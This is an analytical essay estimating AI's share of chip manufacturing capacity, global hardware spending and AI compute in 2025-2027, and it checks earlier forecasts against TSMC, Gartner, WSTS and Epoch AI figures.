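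Dean's forecast was much less accurate for spending than for computing capacity. His $600 billion for AI data centers in 2026 was only about 60% of the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch AI estimates for AI capital expenditure that year. Both sums include buildings. He did not expect spending to pass $1 trillion until 2027, and neither did Aschenbrenner, who forecast $500 billion for 2026. Dean also underestimated growth in 2026. He expected spending to rise 50% that year and 67% in 2027, while TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the capital expenditure of the large cloud companies will rise 98% and then 50%. Part of the extra spending is for more expensive memory, which helps to explain why spending exceeded his forecast by more than computing capacity did.

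Dean's assumption that raw packaging capacity would double each year was close. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By the midpoints of those ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. TSMC had announced growth of 60% a year.

Aschenbrenner, Epoch AI, and Pilz and colleagues all named power as the main obstacle. So far, chip components have been at least as great a problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. High-bandwidth memory became the main bottleneck later in 2025, as Nvidia and Google moved to chips with much more memory, and Epoch AI expects this memory to stay scarce through 2027. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought shortages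 of both logic and memory were keeping cloud companies from spending even more. Power may still become the main limit by 2030, since all three forecasts were mostly about clusters several times larger than those of 2026.

The forecasts also underestimated how soon logic wafers would become scarce. They still looked right for 2025. Dean's figures imply that AI used about 10% of N5 and N3 wafers that year, and Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer output. But in 2026, nearly all the main AI chips began moving to N3 at the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026, including the processors and network chips that go with AI accelerators, and 86% in 2027.

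TSMC's revenue gives a rough idea of AI's share of leading-edge production as a whole. Zheng (2026) reports in *TSMC's Quarterly Net Profit Hits a Record*, for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, that N3 brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, N5 28% and the new 2-nanometer process 8%. If AI bought almost 60% of the N3 wafers, these alone accounted for more than a quarter of the revenue from the three processes. That excludes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use a version of N5. By revenue, AI has therefore already passed the 20% in Epoch AI's projection. If AI takes 86% of N3 in 2027 and the revenue mix stays the same, its N3 wafers alone will account for about 47% of TSMC's revenue from N5 and N3. AI's share of the wafers themselves will be lower if an N3 wafer costs more than an N5 wafer, but it could still exceed Dean's ceiling of about 40%.

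### What AI takes from other products

The table lists the latest estimates of AI's share of each component. The estimates for packaging, HBM and 3- to 5-nanometer logic cover only the four largest chip designers, so AI's full share is higher.

| Component | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | no estimate | no estimate | few |
| HBM, by value | over 90% | no estimate | no estimate | few |
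| 3- to 5-nanometer logic wafers | about 12% | no estimate | no estimate | phones, PCs, networks |
| TSMC's N3 wafers | no estimate | just under 60% | 86% | phones, PCs |
| DRAM wafers used for HBM | 18% | 23% | nearly 30% | ordinary memory |

The estimates for packaging differ somewhat. The more recent one, from Epoch AI, is that the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's capacity in late 2024 and about 80% to 85% after it expanded. By either estimate, AI passed half of this market long ago, and few other buyers remain for it to outbid.

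Logic is different because phones still use many N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues describe phones as a possible "release valve". Expensive memory raises phone prices and reduces sales, so TSMC can give the freed wafers to AI companies. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 N3 wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7 chips or 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The TPUs would add about 3.5 million H100e, or 14% of the 25 million H100e that Dean expected the world to produce in 2026, if Google could also get the memory and packaging for them.

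TSMC has already shifted a long way toward data centers. According to SemiAnalysis, phones fell from 46% to 29% of its revenue, while high-performance computing rose from 36% to 58%. In the third quarter of 2026, phones made up 21% and high-performance computing 68%. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes that high-performance computing includes more than AI, so the 68% doesn't show that AI alone accounts for more than half of revenue.

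Memory makers have also diverted wafers to HBM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM took 18% of the three main suppliers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025. Its latest figures, reported by the Chinese site IT Home in *TrendForce Forecast* (2026), are 23% for 2026 and nearly 30% for 2027. A Samsung executive gave similar numbers in September, about 20% at the time and nearly 30% the following year, according to CNA's *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*. These shares exclude the ordinary DRAM in AI servers, which is also increasing. Nvidia's next server generation carries three times as much per processor.

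A wafer yields far fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM. At the end of 2025, HBM used 18% of DRAM wafers but accounted for only 8% of DRAM bits, and TrendForce expects it to use 30% of wafers and account for 13% of bits at the end of 2027. This limits how much AI gains when other buyers give up memory. In one of Chiam and colleagues' scenarios, sales of consumer devices fall by a quarter, which frees ordinary DRAM equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. If HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per bit, the freed wafers would increase its supply by only about a quarter.

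Memory makers also have less reason to switch production to HBM. Since early 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory has earned more than a wafer of HBM, because HBM is sold under yearly contracts whose prices lag behind the market. AI companies will have to pay more to get more wafers for HBM, and they also need ordinary memory for their servers.

New factories would ease the competition only slowly. Zhang (2026) reports in *TSMC's Earnings Call*, written for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way. An additional N3 factory it announced in October 2026 won't start volume production until the first half of 2028. The company's 2026 capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion is a record but far below what Aschenbrenner's path to 2030 would require. TSMC's chairman said customers kept raising their orders and he couldn't tell whether the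 gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

The supply of skilled workers may also matter in the longer run. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that it will probably keep the world's cumulative computing capacity below 10^36 FLOP by 2034. That limit is more than 100,000 times what Dean's 100 million H100e could compute in a year, so it hardly restricts any of the forecasts for 2030.

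These physical shares don't measure AI's share of the hardware budget. At $30,000 per chip, a wafer that yields 28 working H100s produces about $840,000 worth of chips. Components are also a small part of the cost of AI data centers. The four designers spent about $52 billion on logic, memory and packaging in 2025, while Dean put that year's spending on AI data centers at $400 billion. AI could therefore account for half of the world's hardware spending while phones, PCs and other products still used most of the advanced logic and memory wafers.

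## 2026: how much of the world's hardware spending goes to AI

About 31% of the world's hardware spending in 2026 goes to AI servers, up from about 22% in 2025. If Gartner's forecasts are right, the share will reach about 42% in 2027. Each figure divides one year's spending on AI servers by the same year's total hardware spending, so it doesn't mix stocks and flows as the 2018 extrapolation did. The figures cover all AI servers, whoever owns them and whatever they run.

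### AI servers as a share of all hardware

Gartner's forecast of October 2026, which IT-Online (2026) published in full, has buyers spending $879 billion on data center systems and $847 billion on devices in 2026. For 2027 the amounts are $1,366 billion and $916 billion. In November, Gartner forecast spending on AI-optimized servers of $527.6 billion in 2026 and $957.2 billion in 2027. The shares follow by division:

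2026: 527.6 / (879 + 847) = 31%

2027: 957.2 / (1,366 + 916) = 42%

The 2025 share takes more work. In July, Gartner (2026) put that year's spending at $506 billion for data center systems and $790 billion for devices, but its table has no line for AI servers. Early in 2026, however, Gartner had forecast that spending on AI-optimized servers would grow 49% that year and make up 17% of all AI spending, then expected to total $2.52 trillion. The 2025 amount was therefore about:

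0.17 × 2,520 / 1.49 ≈ $288 billion

Gartner rounded the 17%, so the amount could be between $279 billion and $296 billion, which still gives a share of 22% or 23%.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center systems | 506 | 879 | 1,366 |
| of which AI-optimized servers | about 288 | 528 | 957 |
| Devices | 790 | 847 | 916 |
| Hardware budget | 1,296 | 1,726 | 2,282 |
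| AI servers' share | about 22% | 31% | 42% |

This calculation assumes that Gartner counts AI-optimized servers as part of data center systems. Computer Weekly's *Hyperscalers to spend a trillion dollars on AI optimised hardware* (2025) confirms that the category includes servers and attributes its growth to AI-optimized ones. The amounts are also consistent with this. In February, Gartner (2026) expected data center spending of just over $650 billion for the year, and the percentages above imply that $428 billion of it would go to AI-optimized servers. Computer Weekly reported that Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said at the time that organizations were spending three to four times as much on these as on traditional servers. Traditional servers would then cost $107 billion to $143 billion, leaving $80 billion to $115 billion for storage and networks. If AI servers were a separate category,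 storage and networks would have to cost more than $500 billion.

AI servers thus make up 60% of data center spending in 2026 and 70% in 2027. The share is lower in Europe, at 48%. ITPro's *European IT spending set for 9.9% surge in 2027* (2026) puts spending there at $79.7 billion for AI-optimized servers and $167.6 billion for all data center systems.

### What the 31% leaves out

AI servers need a fast network between them, which Gartner (2026) listed in May as "AI network fabric", separate from servers. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the network adds 23% to the cost of the servers in a training cluster. Adding this raises AI's share to 38% in 2026 and 52% in 2027. The 2027 figure is probably too high, because it would leave only $189 billion for all other servers, storage and network equipment in the world's data centers. AI's share cannot exceed that of all data center systems,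 AI or not, which is 51% in 2026 and 60% in 2027.

Gartner's larger "AI infrastructure" category is unsuitable as a numerator. Mathur, in *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*, gives its total as $1,563 billion in 2026 and $2,397 billion in 2027, which would be 91% and an impossible 105% of the hardware budget. Besides servers and networks, the category includes AI chips, devices and rented AI computing. If a cloud company buys a server and rents it out, adding the rent to the purchase price counts the same machine twice. Rent is a small part of the excess, though, since Gartner (2026) expected only $42 billion of spending on rented AI infrastructure in 2026. Networks, chips and devices make up nearly $1 trillion of that year's total.

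### AI's share of chip revenue

In August, Gartner (2026) also forecast that the "AI data center ecosystem" would account for 36.5% of semiconductor revenue in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030. The 2026 share is about $568 billion of a total of $1,555 billion.

That is more than the $527.6 billion Gartner expects buyers to pay for complete AI servers, so the "ecosystem" must include more than the chips inside them. Network World (2026) reports that Gartner's analysts mention processors, power and optical components, and the technology that connects chips. Some chips may also be in warehouses or unsold servers. The 36.5% and the 31% have different numerators and denominators, so the gap between them doesn't measure how chip-intensive AI is.

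World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which compiles chipmakers' sales, expects an even larger market. Its December 1, 2026, forecast, reported by Libnanews (2026), is $1,803 billion for 2026 and $2,599 billion for 2027.

| Chip revenue, billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, Gartner (August) | 220 | 837 | 1,076 |
| Other chips, Gartner (August) | 589 | 718 | 864 |
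| Memory, WSTS (December) | 230 | 1,023 | 1,535 |
| Other chips, WSTS (December) | 566 | 780 | 1,064 |

WSTS's total is higher than Gartner's mainly because WSTS expects more revenue from memory, part of which comes from AI data centers. Dividing Gartner's $568 billion by WSTS's total gives an AI share of 32%, but this understates the share because the $568 billion leaves out AI's part of that extra revenue.

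The WSTS forecast also conflicts with Gartner's forecast for hardware. WSTS forecasts $1,803 billion in chip revenue for 2026, while Gartner forecasts only $1,726 billion in spending on all the data center equipment and devices that contain most of those chips. In 2025, chip revenue was 61% of the hardware budget. Chips for cars and household appliances account for part of the revenue but can't explain a jump from 61% to over 100%. The chip total probably counts some memory revenue twice, once when a memory maker sells high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia and again when Nvidia sells the finished AI chip. Hardware prices may also lag behind memory prices, because manufacturers still have older stock and contracts. If Gartner's hardware totals don't yet reflect the full price of memory, the 31% may rise or fall, depending on whose machines get more expensive.

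### How much of the growth is price

WSTS expects memory revenue to rise from $230 billion to $1,023 billion in one year, which accounts for 79% of the whole chip market's growth. It attributes the rise to demand from AI data centers and higher selling prices, but does not forecast how many chips memory makers will sell.

Gartner's forecasts allow a rough separation of price and volume. In April, Gartner (2026) expected prices in 2026 to rise 125% for DRAM and 234% for NAND flash, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. It expected total memory revenue to grow 2.93-fold. The revenue growth rates Gartner published in August imply that DRAM brought in about 73% of memory revenue in 2025 and flash the remaining 27%. Weighted in that way, the average price increase is:

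0.73 × 2.25 + 0.27 × 3.34 ≈ 2.54-fold

Volume then grows by a factor of 2.93 / 2.54, or about 15%. Nearly all of the tripling in revenue is therefore price.

Revenue forecasts have risen a lot since April, and most of that increase must also come from higher prices, because Gartner expects little additional factory capacity until 2027. If volume grows by the same 15% in the WSTS forecast, the year's memory would have cost about $265 billion at 2025 prices, and the other $760 billion or so would be the price increase. ITPro's *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (2026) reports a J.P. Morgan estimate that DRAM prices will have risen more than 400% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026.

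### A price rise without any extra chips

A price increase can change AI's share of spending even if every buyer gets the same machines as before. Suppose the world spends $400 billion on AI servers and $1,200 billion on other hardware. Memory makes up 20% of the cost of AI servers ($80 billion) and 10% of the cost of other hardware ($120 billion). All other chips cost $160 billion in each category. Now memory prices triple, and manufacturers raise their prices by exactly the added cost.

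| Case | AI servers | Other hardware | AI's share of hardware | AI's share of chip revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $400 billion | $1,200 billion | 25% | 46% |
| Memory price triples, same machines | $560 billion | $1,440 billion | 28% | 43% |
| Other buyers keep spending $1,200 billion | $560 billion | $1,200 billion | 32% | 48% |
| The purchases in the third case, at the old prices | $400 billion | $1,000 billion | 29% | 51% |

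In the second case, AI's share of hardware spending rises by three percentage points and its share of chip revenue falls by three, even though every buyer gets the same chips as before. The hardware share rises because memory makes up more of the cost of an AI server than of other machines. The chip share falls because AI uses half of the other chips but only 40% of the memory, and the price increase makes memory a larger part of total chip revenue.

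In the third case, other buyers can't or won't spend more, so they get one sixth fewer machines. AI's share of hardware spending reaches 32%. Measured at the old prices, it would be 29%, so about four points of the seven-point increase come from AI getting a larger share of the machines, and the rest comes from higher prices.

Higher memory prices would instead lower AI's share of hardware spending if memory were a larger part of the cost of other hardware than of AI servers. For example, if memory were 10% of the cost of AI servers and 20% of the cost of other hardware, tripling its price would lower AI's share from 25% to 22%.

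Higher memory prices may make AI's share of spending either higher or lower than its real share of hardware. Gartner attributes part of the growth in AI server spending to these prices, but ordinary servers and storage systems also contain a lot of memory. The effect is probably only a few percentage points. If price increases account for 20% of what buyers pay for AI servers in 2026 and 10% of what they pay for other hardware, AI's share without those increases would be 28% instead of 31%. With the two percentages swapped, it would be 33%.

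AI's 36.5% share of chip revenue is probably too low because memory prices have risen since 2025. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a complete AI server costs about 1.64 times as much as the AI chips in it. AI servers worth $527.6 billion would therefore contain AI chips worth about $322 billion, which is 45% of the $718 billion Gartner expects from chips other than memory. The $568 billion for the AI data center ecosystem would then leave at most $246 billion for memory, which is 29% of the world's memory revenue. At 2025 memory prices, AI's share of all chip revenue would then be about 41%.

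This estimate depends on how much the rest of the server costs. If AI chips make up only half of a server's cost, AI accounts for about 37% of spending on other chips and 36% of spending on memory, and memory prices hardly affect its overall share. But if the first estimate is more accurate, AI's share of chip revenue will rise when memory gets cheaper, even if AI companies buy no more than before. This could explain part of the increase to 53% that Gartner expects by 2030.

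### Phones, PCs and other buyers

Spending on hardware other than AI servers still rises in dollars, from about $1,008 billion in 2025 to $1,198 billion in 2026, or 19%, and to $1,325 billion in 2027. Some of the increase is AI network equipment, and much of the rest comes from higher prices. Gartner thinks server prices could reach three times their 2024 level, according to ITPro's article on Europe.

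Gartner expects spending on devices to grow 7.2% in 2026, down from 9.7% in 2025. If average prices rise by more than 7.2%, the number of devices sold will fall even though spending rises. For example, a 15% rise in the average price of a phone or PC would mean about 7% fewer sold.

Lovelock said in February that memory prices were discouraging people from replacing their devices and causing shortages of the cheapest models, whose makers have little profit to absorb higher costs. A company that keeps its PCs for five years instead of four can have just as many computers while buying 20% fewer each year, so some of its purchases drop out of the hardware budget for a while.

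Gartner's Rajeev Rajput predicted in April that memory prices would "destroy, or at least delay" demand outside AI into 2028, Network World reported. If buyers only postpone replacing their PCs, spending on other hardware will recover once prices fall, which will slow the growth of AI's share or even reduce it. If they get used to keeping devices longer, that spending will stay lower. High prices in 2026 and 2027 could therefore make AI's share look more permanent than it is.

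It is unclear how long the price increases will last. In April Gartner expected no meaningful price relief until late 2027, and in October it expected the increases to continue through 2027 before prices began to stabilize. Lovelock told the trade publication CIO Dive that the increases could continue into 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026). Rajput advised companies to be careful about supply contracts that would lock in unfavorable prices beyond 2027, which makes sense only if he expects memory to get cheaper after that.

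The WSTS forecast is some evidence that demand outside AI is weak. WSTS expects revenue from sensors, which are widely used in phones and cars, to grow just 0.6% in 2026, while revenue from logic chips grows 55%. It expects analog chip revenue to grow 20%, but these chips handle tasks such as power supply in almost all electronic devices, and AI data centers need them too. These figures don't measure how many phones or PCs people went without because of AI.

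### The 2018 numbers, eight years later

AI servers make up 31% of the hardware budget in 2026. Wang assumed that dedicated AI clouds would reach 30% about a year earlier.

The match is approximate because some AI servers are outside dedicated AI clouds. Gartner estimated that IT services companies and the largest cloud companies would account for over 70% of spending on AI-optimized servers in 2025. If the clouds' share of purchases is between 70% and 100%, they account for 21% to 31% of the hardware budget in 2026, or 26% to 38% with networks included. Both ranges include 30%, though it is near the top of the first.

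In dollars, the supply of AI hardware arrived on time. Thirty percent of OpenAI's $1 trillion estimate of the world's hardware budget was $300 billion, and buyers spent about $288 billion on AI servers in 2025. In 2026 they are spending $528 billion, which would be more than half of a $1 trillion budget. The actual share is lower because the budget grew, by Gartner's figures, from $877 billion in 2018 to $1,296 billion in 2025 and $1,726 billion in 2026.

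Most of that growth came from AI. Data center spending more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2026, from $210 billion to $879 billion, while spending on devices rose only 27%, from $667 billion to $847 billion. Devices' share of the hardware budget fell from 76% to 49%. AI buyers added their own spending to the total, as in the variant of Wang's calculation in which other buyers keep spending as before, rather than taking half of a fixed amount of hardware from other users.

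The demand side of his extrapolation was much further off, because no single project uses close to 30% of the world's hardware. Grok 4's hardware cost roughly $10 billion, equal to 0.8% of the 2025 hardware budget. The world is buying enough AI servers in 2026 for about 50 projects of that size.

Wang projected that the last step, from 30% of the world's hardware to more than 50%, would take three months. Gartner expects AI servers' share to rise from 31% to 42% in a year, with more expensive memory accounting for part of the increase in spending.

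## End of 2025 to 2026: how much AI compute the frontier developers use

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This counts both owned and rented capacity for research, training and inference. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. These are shares of the AI chips in operation. The two companies' shares of the world's computing hardware budget are much smaller.

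### Chips sold and chips running

Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e were 11% of the first figure and 14% of the second.

The actual delay is uncertain. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. However, Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, before any cloud company has them.

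In September, Epoch AI published updated estimates and explained its method in full in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The table gives the median estimates in millions of H100e. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were running.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Share of running chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
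| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 4% |
| All five | 1.46 | 6.14 | | 38% |

If only 12 million H100e were running, the five developers' share was about 47% rather than 51%, because slower installation would also have left Google and Meta with fewer running chips. The share exceeds half only if installation was slow and Google and Meta also gave their AI labs an unusually large part of their chips. With both at the high end of Epoch AI's ranges, it is about 55%.

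The five developers used a smaller share a year earlier, about 27%. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about 5.3 million H100e were running at the end of 2024.

### From gigawatts to chips

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported of the large estimates because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert these capacities into numbers of chips, Epoch AI needed the power each chip requires and the mix of chips OpenAI used.

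An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its part of the server and network. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but is as fast as 2.53 H100s. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumed that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales. By the end of 2025, that gives OpenAI about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip:

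power: 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts

speed: 1.48 × 1 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e

4.01 H100e ÷ 4,240 watts ≈ 946 H100e per megawatt

At 1,900 megawatts, this comes to 1.8 million H100e. The full model's estimate is 1.74 million because it also accounts for some older, less efficient chips and a 10% chance that OpenAI's power figure includes cooling and other building systems, in which case the total would be just over a million.

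Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's cloud bill, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending rose steadily, it reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 an hour per H100e, that pays for 1.64 million H100e, which matches Epoch AI's median by this method.

The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power figures give 384,000 H100e and the bill gives 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power figures but only 3.2-fold by the bill, hardly faster than the world's stock. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because the bill covers a whole year and has to be converted into a rate for one date. The ranges also overlap, but the evidence that OpenAI outgrew the rest of the industry is weaker than the evidence for how much compute it has.

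For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. Roughly half of that probably powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Blackwell chips. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, alone accounted for about 470,000 H100e, so a total above one million is plausible. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, though it had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

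The two companies' figures also differ in whether they include the computing that cloud companies use to run the developers' models for cloud customers. Anthropic's figure includes it because Anthropic pays for it, and it made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI's figure excludes the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, because OpenAI didn't pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%.

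### Why Google and Meta are harder to estimate

Google owned more AI compute than any other company, about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch AI estimates 3.4 million were running. Google said that about half of its machine learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to customers such as Anthropic but also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI attributed 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind:

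3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 35% and 57% are largely guesses, and Google didn't say whether its "half" meant chips, power or money. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If half went to the cloud business, that would leave only 10% for everything else, including Google's consumer chatbot, search and advertising. At least one of the figures is probably wrong or measures something different.

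Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, with about 1.7 million running. Many of its chips run the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are very profitable, and in early 2025 Meta expected most of that year's capital expenditure to go to its core business. Later that year it made frontier AI a much higher priority. Epoch AI assumed that Meta's AI lab used about half of the running chips, but gave a range of a third to 80%.

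Meta also began renting compute in 2025, signing cloud contracts with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius worth an estimated $7 billion to $8 billion a year. Little of this capacity was available by December, so Epoch AI added only about 90,000 H100e to its estimate of Meta's compute. Once the contracts are fully under way, Meta will have considerably more compute than it owns.

### The other 60%

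If 16 million H100e were running, nearly 10 million served other users. Meta's recommender systems used about 0.8 million. Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, but names smaller developers, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models. Chinese developers are outside the five too, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) starts with the largest American ones.

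Cloud companies have committed much of this compute to customers under long contracts, so OpenAI and Anthropic can get that part only by buying out those customers or waiting for their contracts to end.

Ownership of AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, owned almost none of the chips they used.

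SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, has agreed to rent compute to two other frontier developers. By mid-2026 its two Colossus data centers in Memphis had about 1.4 million H100e. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, agreed to rent about another 280,000 H100e from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October.

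Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX has since grown. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, expected in December 2026. At the price Google pays, that would rent about 940,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would give SpaceX about 2.1 million in total. SpaceX's own lab would then have roughly 800,000, fewer than Anthropic would be renting from SpaceX.

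Google's price works out to about $4.50 an hour per H100e, more than 2.5 times what OpenAI appears to have paid at the end of 2025. Cloud spending is therefore an unreliable measure of capacity when some customers have old contracts and others need chips immediately.

### Growth in 2026

Based on the power figures, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or 17-fold over the two years, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected similar rates for the rest of the year, assuming that the largest cloud companies would again raise their capital expenditure by about 70%.

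Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had $230 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Yet Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the world's AI computing capacity grew only about 2.6-fold in a year, and that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of the money probably went to higher memory prices, and some of it paid for buildings that will receive their chips later.

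Suppliers are still adding capacity quickly. Broadcom, which helps design and supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of compute in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more than the total compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

The two leading customers have also kept spending more. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, put the company's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 amount. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

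As of late November 2026, Epoch AI hadn't updated its September estimates, but power forecasts allow a rough guess for the end of the year. *Future in motion* (Muppidi and Huang) reports that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. This is less than the 5 to 6 GW that some analysts had forecast for both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI hasn't disclosed a comparable figure, so the table uses the analysts' range. The table also assumes that all new capacity is as efficient as Blackwell, at about 1,210 H100e per megawatt, and that the number of H100e running grows 2.6-fold from 16 million a year earlier.

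| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million H100e (11%) | 5.5–6.7 million (13–16%) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million H100e (7%) | 3.7 million (9%) |
| Both | 2.9 million H100e (18%) | 9.2–10.4 million (22–25%) |
| World, running | 16 million H100e | 42 million |

The combined share rises by four to seven percentage points in a year. OpenAI would be close to the 15% to 20% that Dean forecast for each of the two or three largest developers at the end of 2027. The estimate for OpenAI is less certain than Anthropic's because it relies on outside forecasts. Newer chips such as Nvidia's Rubin would raise both companies' figures, while more Trainium2 chips would lower Anthropic's.

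OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from about threefold a year before. Epoch AI expects continued growth at these rates to use up the room for expansion that exists now because other users hold some of the chips.

### Contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars

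Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion through 2045, almost all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centers. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That is about 3% of Gartner's forecast for hardware spending in 2027.

The largest contracts are for about $161 billion with Broadcom, $121 billion with Google, up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX and $110 billion with Amazon. Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its supply in 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices.

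Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit on compute. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the next obstacle. The longer-term risk is greater, because Anthropic must pay for much of the compute it has committed to even if its customers leave (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

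The SpaceX contract is easier to end. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's share of the world's compute could therefore fall quickly if SpaceX wanted the machines for its own lab.

The training pauses of 2026 probably had little effect on these shares. Epoch AI counts the chips available to a developer, whether or not they are in use, and a company that stops a training run can use its chips for experiments or customers. It usually has to pay for them even if they sit idle. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then planned to spend over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A long pause could still lead a developer to sign fewer new contracts, which would reduce its share a year or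 more later.

### One developer's share of the hardware budget

OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 is equal to about 3% of the world's hardware budget:

$50 billion ÷ $1,726 billion = 2.9%

In 2025 the compute bill was $16.3 billion, or 1.3% of the world's $1,296 billion computing hardware budget. If Anthropic spends about as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, or 1.7% of the 2026 budget.

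These percentages compare rent with purchases. Suppose a cloud company buys machines for $60 billion and rents them to a developer for $25 billion a year over four years. Of each year's rent, $15 billion covers the machines and $10 billion covers electricity, buildings, staff and profit. In the first year, the world's hardware spending includes the full $60 billion, but the developer pays only $25 billion. In each of the next three years, the developer pays $25 billion although nobody buys new machines for it. Rent therefore understates the hardware bought for a fast-growing developer and overstates it for one that has stopped growing.

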